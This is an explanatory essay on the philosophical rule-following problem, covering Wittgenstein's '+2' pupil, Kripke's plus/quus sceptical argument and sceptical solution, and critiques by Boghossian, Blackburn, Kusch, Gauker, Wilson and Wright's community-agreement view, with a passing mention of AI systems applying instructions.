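# Rule-following and community agreement: what makes a new application of a rule correct, for people and for AI systems

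## How a rule is supposed to settle cases nobody has met

Philosophers of language and mind study rule-following, in which people learn a rule from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. A new case is one that neither their training nor any earlier application of the rule has covered. Everyone does this constantly, for instance when adding two numbers they have never added before, or carrying out an order in circumstances that the person who gave it never thought about. Engineers now expect AI systems to do something similar with instructions. Some of these applications are correct and others are mistakes. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference, and in particular about whether any fact beyond people's agreement makes one application correct and another incorrect. The modern discussion starts from remarks by Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) and took its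 present shape after the American philosopher Saul Kripke published a short book about them, *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, in 1982.

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has mastered the natural numbers and is learning to write out other series on command. Given the order "+2", he writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and he passes his teacher's exercises and tests up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher tells him to look at how he began the series, but the pupil doesn't see the problem. He thought this was what the teacher wanted, and as far as he can tell he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples won't help, because he agrees with all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands the order as other people would understand "Add 2 up to 1000,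 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". He compares him to someone who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

The ordinary view is that the pupil has made a mistake, and that 1004 was a mistake before he wrote it. The rule "add 2" already required 1002 after 1000, even if nobody had ever written the one after the other. Philosophers say that an action *accords* with a rule when it is correct by that rule, so writing 1002, but not 1004, accords with "add 2". Wittgenstein suggests that people picture the beginning of the series as the visible stretch of rails that run on, unseen, to infinity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* divides the ordinary view into two claims, that people meant something specific by their words in the past, and that what they meant determines the correct way to use those words now and later. Crispin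 Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, discusses a closely related idea called the objectivity of meaning, that what a sentence means, together with the way things are, settles whether it is true, even if nobody investigates.

The same is true of words outside arithmetic. Boghossian (1989) observes in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that if a speaker means horse by "horse", it is correct for her to apply the word to horses on Alpha Centauri and in Imperial Armenia, and incorrect to apply it to cows anywhere. This holds even though she has never thought about horses in either place. The view seems close to undeniable, and the difficulty arises only when one asks what, at the time she was taught the word, settled its correct use in cases she had never considered.

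Suppose the teacher answers that the right step is the one that accords with the order as he meant it. The order has infinitely many steps, such as writing 1868 after 1866 and 100036 after 100034, so he can't have had each of them in mind. He may protest that he already knew, when he gave the order, that 1002 comes after 1000. Wittgenstein lets him say so, but takes it to mean something like "if someone had asked me then, I would have said 1002", which is the same sort of claim as "if he had fallen into the water, I would have jumped in after him". That may well be true, but it describes what the teacher would have done, and the ordinary view was supposed to be about what the order required.

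### Plus and quus

Kripke turned the pupil's case into a puzzle about the teacher, or about anybody. Take a woman who has done a good many sums in her life, none of them with a number as large as 57. (Real adults have gone higher, but everyone's past is finite, so for everyone there is some such number, and 57 keeps the arithmetic small.) Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, if she wants to go on using "+" the way she always has. According to the sceptic, what she meant by "+" all along was a different function, which Kripke calls *quus* or quaddition:

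x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every answer she has ever given fits both plus and quus. When she worked out 12 + 10, both numbers were below 57, so quus gives 22, the same as plus. Both functions also give 110 for 55 + 55 and 112 for 56 + 56. With 68 and 57, they give different answers for the first time. Plus gives 125, while quus gives 5 because the numbers are no longer both below 57.

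Kripke concedes that the sceptic's hypothesis is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about the woman makes it false, and the challenge is to say which. The fact can't be that she once told herself to answer 125, because she never did. She intended to apply the same function as before. Kripke states the problem with this in a sentence Sider quotes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*: "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples".

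More examples would not help. If her schooling had included 68 + 57 = 125, the sceptic would only have to raise the threshold to 69. For any finite list of sums, any pair of numbers *a* and *b* not on the list, and any number *k*, there is a function that gives *k* for *a* and *b* and the ordinary sum everywhere else. No party to the debate disputes this mathematics. Since both that function and addition match the whole list, a finite list of examples by itself never favours one answer to a new case over another.

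The natural reply is that she learned a method for adding, not a list of answers, and the method covers every case. To add 68 and 57, she can make a heap of 68 marbles and a heap of 57, push them together, and count the result. Anyone who does that gets 125. Kripke considers a reply of this kind, on which the general instruction is "engraved on my mind as on a slate". His sceptic answers that the instruction contains the word "count", and she has counted only finitely many heaps. Perhaps by "count" she meant *quount*, where to quount a heap is to count it in the usual way unless it came from joining two heaps, one of which held 57 or more things, in which case the answer is 5. She can explain that by "count" she meant touching each marble once and saying the next numeral each time, but the sceptic can question what she meant by "next" in the same way, and the pupil and his teacher have already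 disagreed about what comes next.

Explaining a rule by restating it leads to a regress of interpretations. Wittgenstein proposes to keep the word "interpretation" for the substitution of one expression of a rule for another. In that sense, each explanation is an interpretation of the one before, and each can itself be taken in more than one way. An interpretation, he writes, "still hangs in the air along with what it interprets". Putting the instruction in thought instead of speech doesn't stop the regress. Boghossian, setting out the sceptic's case, explains that a thought about how to use "+" can help fix the meaning of "+" only if the thought already has a settled content, and then one has to ask what settled that content.

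Replacing the instruction with an image or a feeling that comes with understanding does not stop the regress. Wittgenstein considers a man who identifies red by picking the colour whose image comes to him when he hears the word. The man still has to know which colour it is an image of, and he has to apply the image to the swatches in front of him, much as he had to apply the word. A feeling helps even less. Kripke supposes that a headache with a special quality accompanies every thought of the plus sign, and asks how this headache could help anyone decide between 125 and 5. Calling the inner guide an intuition adds nothing, since an intuition can be wrong and something else has to determine whether it is.

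Almost everybody with some scientific training thinks of another reply, that addition is a much simpler hypothesis than quaddition, with its arbitrary threshold, so surely she meant addition. Kripke answers that simplicity helps people choose between competing hypotheses about a fact, but they can't use it to work out what kind of fact the hypotheses are about. If some fact makes it true that she meant plus, simplicity may be good evidence for that fact, but the sceptic was asking what the fact is.

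Wittgenstein states the upshot himself in section 201 of the *Investigations*: it seems that no rule could determine a course of action, because every course of action can be made out to accord with the rule. Kripke takes this paradox to be the central problem of the book. But in the next paragraph Wittgenstein says that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding, and that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation. Readers have disagreed ever since about whether Kripke got Wittgenstein right. Kripke offered the argument only as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", and it needs an answer whether or not Wittgenstein held it.

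### What an answer has to do

For Kripke, an answer must say what fact about the speaker makes it true that she means plus rather than quus. It must also show how she is justified in answering 125, so the fact must somehow "contain" directions for what she should say in each case.

The fact that settles what a speaker means by a word has to meet two conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls the first the extensionality condition, because the fact has to pick out all the correct applications of the rule. For addition, it has to select 4 for 2 + 2, 110 for 55 + 55, 125 for 68 + 57, and so on without end. For "green", it has to select the green things and leave out things that are green before some date and blue after it. Few philosophers object to this condition. The second, the normativity condition, concerns what the speaker *ought*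 to say. If she meant plus, she should answer 125 to be faithful to what she meant, though she may answer something else because she is tired or forgets to carry. Kripke objects that several candidate facts, above all facts about a speaker's dispositions (what she would do in given circumstances), determine what she will answer rather than what she should answer.

Philosophers disagree about how much that "should" involves. On Boghossian's modest reading, to say that meaning is normative is only to say that meaningful words have conditions of correct use. If "green" means green, it applies correctly to some things and not to others. One stronger reading holds that meaning something by a word places the speaker under real obligations, which no plain description of her could capture. Another holds that the fact about what she means must guide her and be something she could cite in defence of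 her answer, so that the answer isn't an unjustified guess. An account that sorted every application correctly, and did so as a matter of what is correct and not only of what people do, would nearly solve the puzzle on the modest reading but could still fail on the stronger ones.

The modest reading, on which some uses of "green" or "+" are correct and others are not, seems the better standard for an answer, at least at the start. Whether words also impose obligations is controversial, and a philosopher can deny that they do without giving up much. It is far harder to deny that some uses are correct and others are not, and that distinction is enough to make the quus puzzle serious.

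### A question about what there is

Unlike a sceptic who asks how anyone can be sure she isn't dreaming, this one grants the woman a perfect memory of everything she has said, done and thought. He also lets her calculate without error and gives her access to every fact about her mind and behaviour that might bear on the question. He says she still can't point to anything that made plus the function she meant. Kripke adds that "not even what an omniscient God would know" could establish which one it was, and calls the talk of God a dramatic device. If a being who knew all the facts could not find this one, it probably doesn't exist.

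On the usual reading, the argument is about which facts exist, and its talk of knowledge is only a way of presenting it. Alexander Miller defends this reading in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* (2024) by stating the argument without mentioning knowledge. In his version, if a speaker means addition by "+", then some fact about her mental life, her dispositions or her social history constitutes her meaning it. No such fact does, so she doesn't mean addition by "+". Blackburn (1984) similarly says that scepticism's role here is to force people to rethink their conception of a certain kind of fact, not to establish a conclusion about certainty.

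Hannah Ginsborg disagrees, and argues for an epistemological reading in *Putting Wittgenstein Back into Kripkenstein* (2024) and earlier work. Miller sets out its steps. Unless the woman knows that she meant addition, she doesn't know that she ought to answer 125 to accord with her earlier use of "+". No evidence she could obtain would justify the claim that she meant addition, so she doesn't know how she ought to go on. But to mean anything by an expression, a person has to know how she ought to use it to accord with her previous uses. Therefore, she means nothing by "+". The conclusion is still that there is no meaning, but on this reading it depends on her lack of knowledge.

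Ginsborg prefers this version mainly because the usual one is too easy to escape. One could simply declare that facts about meaning are basic facts of their own kind, which Kripke left off his list. Miller replies that anyone who declares this still has to explain how people can know what they mean directly, without inference, when what they mean also has to fit what they go on to do in situations they have not yet considered. That reply seems right, but it shows only that the escape leaves something difficult to explain, and some philosophers have accepted that difficulty. The two readings differ less over what makes a new application correct than the dispute suggests. On both, the woman does not mean anything by "+", and better evidence about her could not solve the problem.

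The sceptic begins with what she meant in the past because he needs words with a settled present meaning to state his challenge. Once he has shown that nothing made it true that she meant plus then, he can point out that the same goes for what she means now.

### Three questions that run together

Three questions are easy to confuse: which rule is in force, what it requires in the case at hand, and whether somebody is following it or merely conforming to it.

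Kripke's sceptic asks which rule the woman is following. He agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, just as she should agree that quus gives 5 for the same pair. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which her answer might be correct: arithmetically, because 125 is the sum, and "meta-linguistically", because her sign "+" stands for addition. He disputes only the second, so doing the addition again does not answer him.

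What a rule requires can remain open even when nobody doubts which rule it is. People may all understand what "the first prime number after 1,000,000" means before anyone has calculated that it is 1,000,003. Kripke's version of the puzzle assumes that a function, once someone has picked it out, settles its own values whatever anyone thinks. Wittgenstein is less willing to assume this. When the teacher says that all the right steps follow from his sentence about writing "the next but one number", Wittgenstein replies that what follows from that sentence, at any stage, is just what is in question. Someone who pursues this objection doubts that even a fully specified rule determines its new cases by itself. That doubt is different from the one about quus, and answering either could leave the other unresolved.

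Following a rule is different from conforming to it. The house numbers on one side of a street conform to "add 2", but the houses don't follow that rule. To follow a rule is to act because of it and be answerable to it, whereas conforming only requires outputs that fit. Wittgenstein imagines two members of a tribe that has no games, who sit down at a board and go through the moves of chess. An observer would say they were playing. If they instead yelled and stamped their feet in ways that could be translated into the same moves, the observer would be much less sure, although the fit with the rules would be just as exact. PhilPapers' *Rule-Following* includes both aspects in its account of a rule, as something that can help produce and explain an action and that the action can accord with or fail to accord with. Wittgenstein also insists that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same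 as obeying it, because otherwise nobody could ever be mistaken about it.

Most commentators describe the pupil, or at least classmates who continue the series as expected, as applying the rule "add 2" over and over. Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, objects that he is still learning. Children learn to continue a series before they grasp the rule that describes it, and they come to grasp such rules partly by continuing series. If so, a child can get something right or wrong that is more than conforming to the rule but less than following it.

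### Realism, irrealism and the main answers

Realism about rules is the view that facts determine which rule someone is following. Realists usually add that these facts also settle which actions accord with the rule in cases nobody has considered yet.

Irrealism about rules is the view that no facts make it true that someone follows one rule rather than another. In one version, error theory, people who say what rule someone follows are trying to state a fact, but what they say is always false. In the other, non-factualism, they are not trying to state a fact and are using their words for some other purpose.

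A *straight solution* answers Kripke's sceptic by naming the fact that the sceptic says is missing. Some philosophers look for it in the speaker's dispositions or in natural similarities between things, and others hold that following a rule is a basic fact, or part of a practice that nobody can explain in simpler terms. A *sceptical solution*, the kind Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, grants that there is no such fact and explains why people may still talk about meaning by describing when a community licenses its members to say that someone follows a rule. The *keeping-in-step view* makes the bolder claim that a judgment applying a rule is correct only because it matches what the community of followers does or accepts. These positions differ most sharply on whether a whole community can misapply its own rule, and on whether anyone can deny that there are facts about rules without relying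 on such facts.

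## Kripke's Wittgenstein: no meaning facts, only conditions for saying that someone follows a rule

Kripke's sceptic rejects every fact he can think of that might make "+" mean plus, and concludes that nobody means anything by any word. Kripke calls this conclusion "insane and intolerable", and in his third chapter he describes a way to accept most of the sceptic's argument without accepting the conclusion. He presents this solution on Wittgenstein's behalf and, as *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* notes, endorses neither the argument nor the solution. Philosophers therefore tend to credit both to "Kripke's Wittgenstein", whom they treat as distinct from Kripke and Wittgenstein. Kripke's Wittgenstein agrees with the sceptic that no fact makes Jones mean plus rather than quus, but denies that Jones therefore means nothing.

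### Giving up truth conditions

That combination sounds inconsistent, and Miller (2020), in *What is the Sceptical Solution?*, explains it by comparison with morality. Suppose that "it is right for Jones to help the injured child" is true only if Jones has a reason to help that binds him whatever he wants, and that there are no such reasons. Then the sentence is false, and so is every other claim that some action is right. Philosophers who want to avoid this result can deny that the sentence is meant to report such a reason. Emotivists such as A. J. Ayer held that people use moral sentences to express attitudes, in which case the lack of such reasons doesn't make the sentences false.

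The sceptic's argument about meaning has the same structure. The sceptic assumes that "Jones means addition by '+'" is true only if some fact about Jones or his community makes sums the correct answers and lets Jones know how he ought to use the sign. If there is no such fact, the sentence is false, and so is every other statement that someone means something by a word.

Someone who offers a straight solution either names the fact that makes "Jones means addition by 'plus'" true or argues that the skeptic demands too much of such a fact. Kripke's Wittgenstein agrees with the skeptic that there is no such fact, but he denies that the sentence needs one, because he doesn't think it gets its meaning from a condition that would make it true.

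Kripke's Wittgenstein needs some other account of what it means to say that someone follows a rule. According to Kripke, Wittgenstein explained the meaning of a sentence in his early book, the *Tractatus* (1921), by its truth conditions, which are what must be the case for it to be true. In the *Investigations* he gave this up and asked instead when people may properly say the sentence, and what use there is in their saying it then. A sentence's assertability conditions are the circumstances in which a community licenses its members to say it.

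Miller warns that Kripke's Wittgenstein can't treat the conditions for saying that Jones means addition as evidence that he does. Water running down the window entitles someone to say that it is raining, presumably because rain causes wet windows and the water is therefore evidence of rain. Jones's answers can't be evidence of what he means in this way, because the sceptic has just argued that there is no fact about what he means. On this view, the only justification for saying that Jones means addition is that the practice of saying such things at such times is useful.

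The change also applies to far more than talk about meaning. Emotivists accepted that sentences about tables and rocks have truth conditions, but Kripke's Wittgenstein denies that sentences of any kind have them, including his own. Wright doubts that this is coherent.

### When people say that Jones means addition

Kripke proposes looking at when people actually say that someone follows a rule. Suppose Smith wants to know whether Jones means addition by "+". Smith can only go by what Jones says and does, so he compares Jones's answers with the ones he is inclined to give himself. According to Kripke's condition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones's answers have to agree with the community's in enough cases, especially simple ones, and his wrong answers should not often be "bizarrely wrong". If Jones says that 68 + 57 is 115, Smith will suppose that he forgot to carry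 the 1 and will still say that he means addition. But nobody can see how someone who was trying to add could have arrived at 5. If Jones keeps giving answers like that, Smith will judge that he doesn't mean addition, or that he used to but no longer does.

When Jones does the sum himself, he doesn't first check what other people would say. He answers 125 because he is inclined to. Kripke thinks Jones ultimately has no deeper reason for his answer, and in that sense applies the rule "blindly".

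People have good reason to keep track of one another in this way. In Kripke's example, adapted from the opening of the *Investigations*, a customer gives a grocer a slip marked "five red apples". The grocer recites the numerals up to five and hands over an apple at each one. The customer can shop there again, because the grocer's inclinations with "five", "red" and "apple" match his own. Miller adds that one should be careful about lending money to a man who means quaddition, because after loans of £68 and £57 he might sincerely believe that he owed £5. Saying that Jones means addition is roughly vouching that others can rely on his answers.

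Kripke's Wittgenstein treats it as a brute fact about human beings that, after similar training, they nearly all go on in the same way. He can't explain this agreement as most people would, by saying that Smith, Jones and the grocer have all grasped the same rule, because that would bring back the fact about meaning he has given up. He thinks that talk of grasping a rule depends on the agreement. Kripke therefore reads the sentence "if Jones means addition, he will answer 125" backwards. People who accept it commit themselves to withdrawing the claim that Jones means addition if he gives too many answers like 5. They aren't describing a state of Jones that produces the answer.

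### The parallel with Hume

Kripke models the solution on David Hume's eighteenth-century treatment of causation. When one billiard ball strikes another and the second rolls away, people say the impact made it roll. Hume could find nothing in the two events that connects them in this way. He found only that events of the second kind had regularly followed events of the first, and that after enough repetitions people come to expect the second when they see the first. Kripke takes Hume to deny that any fact about the two events, considered by themselves, makes one the cause of the other. People can still call it the cause because the pair belongs to a larger regularity. Similarly, nothing about Jones by himself makes him mean addition, but people can say he does because his answers fit the pattern of everyone else's.

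Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, accepts that the comparison with Hume is useful but thinks Kripke starts from the wrong part of Hume. Hume used the phrase "sceptical solution" for his view that custom, not reasoning, leads people to expect the future to resemble the past. He did not use it for his account of causation, which comes two sections later in the same book. Blackburn sees nothing especially sceptical in that account, since Hume reinterprets what people are doing when they talk about causes and leaves them free to carry on talking that way. A Humean of Blackburn's sort would therefore avoid Kripke's repeated statement that there is "no fact" about what Jones means, because saying that Jones really does mean addition is part of the ordinary talk this Humean wants to protect.

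### Jones alone, and Robinson Crusoe

On Kripke's reading of Hume, two events in an otherwise empty universe could not be cause and effect. The corresponding claim about rules is that a person "considered in isolation" can't follow one. To see why, suppose that Jones has lived alone since birth, so there is no one whose answers could be compared with his. Miller works out when it would be appropriate to make each of four statements, first about this Jones and then about a Jones who lives among other people.

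| Statement | In order for a solitary Jones when | In order for Jones in a community when |
|---|---|---|
| "125 is the correct answer to 68 + 57" | Jones is confidently inclined to answer 125 | the community is confidently inclined to answer 125 |
| "It seems to Jones that 125 is the correct answer" | Jones is confidently inclined to answer 125 | Jones is confidently inclined to answer 125 |
| "Jones means addition by '+'" | Jones is confident that he knows how to go on | Jones is inclined to answer as the community does when it is confident that it knows how to go on |
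| "It seems to Jones that he means addition by '+'" | Jones is confident that he knows how to go on | Jones is confident that he knows how to go on |

When Jones is considered in isolation, the conditions for his being right are the same as those for his seeming right to himself. Nobody could be in a position to say that he was inclined to answer 125 but should have answered 5, or the reverse. A rule has to allow for mistakes, so Kripke concludes that talk of rules does not apply to Jones in isolation. Once other people are considered, their inclinations can conflict with his, and an answer can seem right to Jones without being right.

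Kripke holds that, on this view, a physically isolated person can still be said to follow rules. Other people can watch Robinson Crusoe on his island, or imagine watching him, and apply the tests they use on each other. If he passes, they may say that he follows rules, and in saying so, Kripke writes, "we are taking him into our community and applying our criteria". Crusoe can't be said to follow rules only when he is considered apart from any community.

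This concession is hard to interpret. Blackburn borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett, in which a man who has been alone on an island since birth finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and learns to solve it. He can solve it whenever he likes, perhaps only with diagrams he has drawn, so he isn't turning the faces at random. Anyone who thinks about this man has to use the ordinary tests for rule-following, which they learned from other people. But they also have to use ordinary concepts to think about a tree on an uninhabited island, and nobody infers that the tree depends on the people thinking about it. Blackburn thinks the islander would have been following a rule whatever anyone else thought.

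Kripke's Wittgenstein could reply that "he was following a rule before anyone noticed him" is, like other claims about rule-following, something people are justified in saying under certain conditions, and that those conditions are met here. That seems to be the reply he should give, but it gives up most of what was striking about his view. On this reply, the islander was following a rule while he was alone, and the community is needed only in the sense that somebody has to be around to say so.

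Blackburn also doubts that the community is better placed than the individual. Kripke lets its members see one another as following the same rule without any fact that makes it so. A solitary person can just as well see himself today as following the rule he followed yesterday. Both have only a finite number of past answers to go on, so either the sceptic's question should be fatal to both, or both may carry on in spite of it. Miller blocks the comparison by defining a community as two or more people who can talk to each other at a given time, which a man and his past self can't do. But this definition leaves open why the difference should matter. One possible reason is that yesterday's Jones can't object to what today's Jones writes, though he can leave notes, and today's Jones can find that his answer conflicts with them.

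### Not a majority vote

On page 111 of his book, Kripke warns readers not to credit Wittgenstein with a theory that defines the right answer to a "plus" question, such as 68 + 57, as the one "(nearly) all the linguistic community would give". Many readers have taken the account that way anyway. Such a theory would be a straight solution, because it would state what makes it true that people mean a certain function. Kripke calls it a social version of the dispositional theory and thinks that at least some of the same objections apply.

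One of those objections is that dispositions are finite. As Blackburn points out, some numbers are too big for anyone in the community to add. The whole community's dispositions therefore fit addition no better than they fit a function that differs from addition only for numbers of that size. The sceptic can then ask what makes it true that the community means plus, just as he asked about Jones.

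Miller finds the confusion in published accounts by Claudine Verheggen and Paul Horwich. Both, in effect, attribute to Kripke the view that what a speaker means depends on what her community means, as if the sceptical argument did not also apply to the community's meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the language of assertability conditions, but gives the condition for "green" as "'Green' applies to this object if and only if others are inclined to apply" it. Taken literally, that is a truth condition, and it makes the correct use of "green" depend on what other people are inclined to say. Kripke's Wittgenstein claims only that people will *say* the word applies when they are inclined to apply it.

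If everyone began to answer 5 to 68 + 57, then 5 would be the right answer on the majority theory. Kripke's Wittgenstein can predict that people would call 5 right and tell anyone who said 125 that he was wrong, but he has no theory that implies they would be correct or mistaken. He doesn't explain what makes 125 the correct answer when nobody has done the sum before, and he holds that people can do without an explanation. The keeping-in-step view, which Wright has discussed, does give one, but it commits its defenders to something Kripke disclaims.

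### A condition that mentions only Jones

The case against the solitary Jones depends on there being no circumstances in which one could say that a person on his own had made a mistake. Boghossian argues that there are such circumstances, and credits the point to Colin McGinn and to Goldfarb's *Kripke on Wittgenstein on Rules* (1985). For example, one could say that Jones means addition if he has answered most of the "+" questions put to him so far with the sum. This condition refers only to Jones. It is rough, and one would want to give more weight to easy sums and allow for systematic slips, but Kripke's condition is rough too.

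Boghossian can answer the objection that this takes the meaning of "sum" for granted in the same way that Kripke answers a similar objection to his own account. Kripke's account uses the word "agreement", which a sufficiently strange person could understand in a quus-like way, and he replies that Wittgenstein has to describe the practice in some language. The sceptic also never doubted that 68 and 57 have a sum.

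Boghossian also argues that people don't really use the communal condition, or at least that it isn't the basic one. Suppose that Smith is drunk, or is growing senile and knows it. He works out 68 + 57, gets 131, and hears Jones say 125. It would be absurd for Smith to refuse to credit Jones with addition because their answers differ. The condition must therefore be that Jones should agree with Smith's answers when Smith is adding reliably. But adding reliably means giving the sum, so Smith is only requiring Jones to give the sum. The mention of Smith's own answers is redundant, and the communal condition depends on the solitary one.

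Widening the comparison from Smith to all competent adders doesn't help much, because "competent" needs explaining just as "reliable" did. A better defence starts from how Smith would apply the solitary condition. He can't tell whether Jones has given the sum without adding the numbers himself, asking somebody or using a calculator. He discounts his own drunken answers because he expects them to differ from his sober ones and from other people's. People find out what the sum is by comparing answers, even if the condition they state doesn't mention comparison.

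This seems right as a description of human life, and the drunken judge doesn't refute it. But it doesn't show that Jones needs other people. He can add a column again from the bottom up, or go back to it the next morning, and find that his first answer was wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker made a related point against Kripke in 1984. They argued that a practice requires an action to be repeated regularly on many occasions, but not by many agents.

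Boghossian also objects that a description of this kind can't establish Kripke's conclusion. Kripke's Wittgenstein only reports when people in fact say that someone means addition. He can't argue about when they *ought* to say it, because he would need some idea of what would make the statement true, and he has given that up. Even if everyone's actual conditions for saying it mentioned a community, it would follow only that our language is communal, whereas Kripke promised to show that every possible language must be.

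The contrast between being right and seeming right was perhaps meant to show that *any* language needs more than one speaker. But it shows this only if no condition for saying "he made a mistake" fits a person on his own, and the solitary condition, that Jones has made a mistake when his answer isn't the sum, does fit. Unless a defender of Kripke can explain what is wrong with that condition, he can't infer how all language must be from how people happen to talk.

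### Two ways of defending the sceptical solution

Martin Kusch, who wrote a book defending Kripke's Wittgenstein, narrows the claim about the community. He is concerned with languages that only one person in fact uses, whether or not others could learn them, and he distinguishes physical from social isolation. People are physically alone for much of the day but still belong to a society, so neither a shipwrecked sailor who grew up in a port nor a woman doing her accounts in an empty house is a counterexample. Only someone who has been alone since birth would test the claim, and ordinary intuitions about such a person are probably less trustworthy.

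According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kusch takes the sceptic's target to be a mental state that guides and instructs the speaker, and that she could cite to justify both her answer and the way she reached it. If there is no such state, the solitary Jones who rechecks his column has no inner standard to check it against, only a second inclination to compare with the first. This makes his position seem weaker. But Smith and the grocer have no inner standard either, and it is hard to see why another person's inclination should count for something when Jones's own second thoughts count for nothing. Other people can surprise Jones and hold him to account in ways he can't manage by himself. A defender could perhaps build an argument on that, but it would have to go beyond what Kripke says about assertability conditions.

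Christopher Gauker would replace those conditions. In *A new skeptical solution*, Gauker (1999) keeps the general strategy of explaining the role of talk about meaning instead of saying what meaning is, and he denies that this strategy refutes itself. But he thinks Kripke explained neither when people are justified in attributing meanings nor how doing so helps them. On his proposal, a sentence is assertable, roughly, if saying it facilitates cooperation, regardless of the speaker's evidence. Talk about meaning exists to resolve certain conflicts between the things people assert. Suppose one clerk reports that the shop has 125 apples and another reports that it has 5. They can't use both reports to fill the same order. When somebody points out that the second clerk uses "+" for quaddition, the clerks can stop arguing about the number of apples and fill the order.

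Gauker's version suits Crusoe better than Kripke's does. It allows people to properly attribute meanings to someone outside their community without treating him as a member, even though the whole reason for the practice lies inside the community. The drunken judge is also less of a problem, because agreement with his answers is no longer the test. The weak point seems to be the link between cooperation and being right. Flattery and tactful lies often help people cooperate, so Gauker needs some way to keep them from counting as assertable in the same sense as "68 + 57 is 125", and relies heavily on the word "roughly" to do so.

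### Whether the facts were ever given up

All of this assumes, as most commentators do, that Kripke's Wittgenstein denies that there are facts about meaning. George Wilson argued in 1994 that these commentators had misidentified what Kripke's Wittgenstein rejects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilson distinguishes a basic conclusion, that nothing about a speaker constitutes her meaning something in the way the sceptic demands, from a radical one, that nobody means anything. On his reading, Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts the basic conclusion but rejects the radical one. Wilson thinks this leaves room for facts about meaning, as long as one gives up a particular picture of them, which he calls classical realism.

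In that picture, a speaker first singles out a property, such as greenness or the addition function, and then attaches her word to it, which makes the property the standard for using the word from then on. Wilson thinks the sceptic shows that she can't do this. She would have to pick out addition rather than quaddition before she has words for either, and every way of doing so that Kripke considers fits both. Wilson proposes instead that what people mean by an expression "gets settled only over the course of time", as they go on using it. Miller lists Alex Byrne and Kusch among those who also think the sceptical solution leaves facts about meaning in place, and disagrees with them all.

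The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records two objections to Wilson. Michael Kremer argued in 2000 that Wilson's view is liable to collapse into a form of subjectivism. The danger arises because, if later use settles what a word meant, it becomes hard to say that the later use was mistaken. Miller argued in 2010 that the view falls to the challenge it was meant to avoid. The woman who has never added a number as large as 57 shows why someone might think so. If what she means by "+" is settled only as she goes on, it may not have been settled when she first met 68 + 57. In that case, nothing about her would have made 125, rather than 5, the answer she ought to give, which is what the sceptic claimed.

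On a more modest view, there are facts about meaning, but only in a minimal sense of "fact". Wittgenstein held that "it is a fact that Jones means addition" says no more than "Jones means addition". If so, anyone entitled to say that Jones means addition is also entitled to call it a fact, and Blackburn thinks a faithful follower of Wittgenstein should be happy to say both. Šumonja, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein and Semantic Factualism*, reads Kripke's Wittgenstein this way, as holding that facts about meaning exist simply because people ordinarily say so. He is arguing against Miller, though Miller's own view is similar. Miller calls the sceptical solution a kind of quasi-realism, Blackburn's name for the view that people may legitimately talk as if there were facts of some kind even when their talk has another purpose.

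The choice between these two readings makes little difference to the woman doing her sum. Facts that exist because people ordinarily say so can't explain why people should say one thing rather than another in a new case. On either reading, she answers 125 because she is inclined to, and other people accept the answer because they are inclined to give it too.

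## The view that correctness is only keeping in step with other people

On the keeping-in-step view, 125 is the right answer to 68 + 57 only because it matches what other people who add say or accept. Kripke's Wittgenstein declines to give any such explanation. The best argument for the view comes from Crispin Wright's *Wittgenstein on the Foundations of Mathematics* (1980), which offers the view as a reading of Wittgenstein.

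Wright came to the problem through arithmetic. Goldbach's Conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody will ever be able to check this for most even numbers, because they are too big even to write down. People still take the conjecture to be true or false of each one. Wright (2012) recalls in *Replies Part I* that he had never asked what they assume in doing so until he read Wittgenstein in 1965. If people give words their meaning by using them, the meaning has to come from a finite amount of use, and it is hard to see how that could determine how the words apply to numbers nobody will ever deal with.

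### Wright's argument

John McDowell (1984), in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*, reconstructs the argument from Wright's book before attacking it. The argument starts from a natural picture of learning, in which a teacher gives a learner some examples and the learner catches on. From then on, she seems to know directly how she understands the word, and she assumes that other people understand it in the same way.

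Suppose she has learned "green" and sees a turquoise cup in a shade nobody ever showed her. She looks carefully and decides that it is green. This verdict will seem to her to fit her understanding of the word, but if she had decided that the cup was not green, that verdict would have seemed to fit just as well. She can look again in daylight and change her mind, but then the new verdict will seem to fit. Wright concludes that, once she has taken proper care, she cannot distinguish a verdict that seems to fit her understanding from one that really does.

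She can be wrong once there are other people to compare her with. If everyone else calls the cup blue and nobody can persuade her to agree, she is out of step with them, and what seems right to her now differs from what people accept as right.

Wright denies that her mistake was to miss a common pattern that the others have grasped, because the community is in the same position with its pattern as she was with hers. Whatever its members agree on after due care will seem to them to fit what they have always meant by "green". If her inclination to call the cup green wasn't the recognition of a pattern while she was alone, it wouldn't become one just because other people shared it. Wright concludes that the community doesn't go right or wrong about the cup but "just goes", because "for the community itself there is no authority, so no standard to meet".

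A verdict is *ratification-independent* if it is correct whether or not anyone ever endorses it. Wright concludes that no application of a word is correct in that way. People can still say that words commit them to speaking in certain ways, provided they don't think the commitments exist before anyone has given a verdict.

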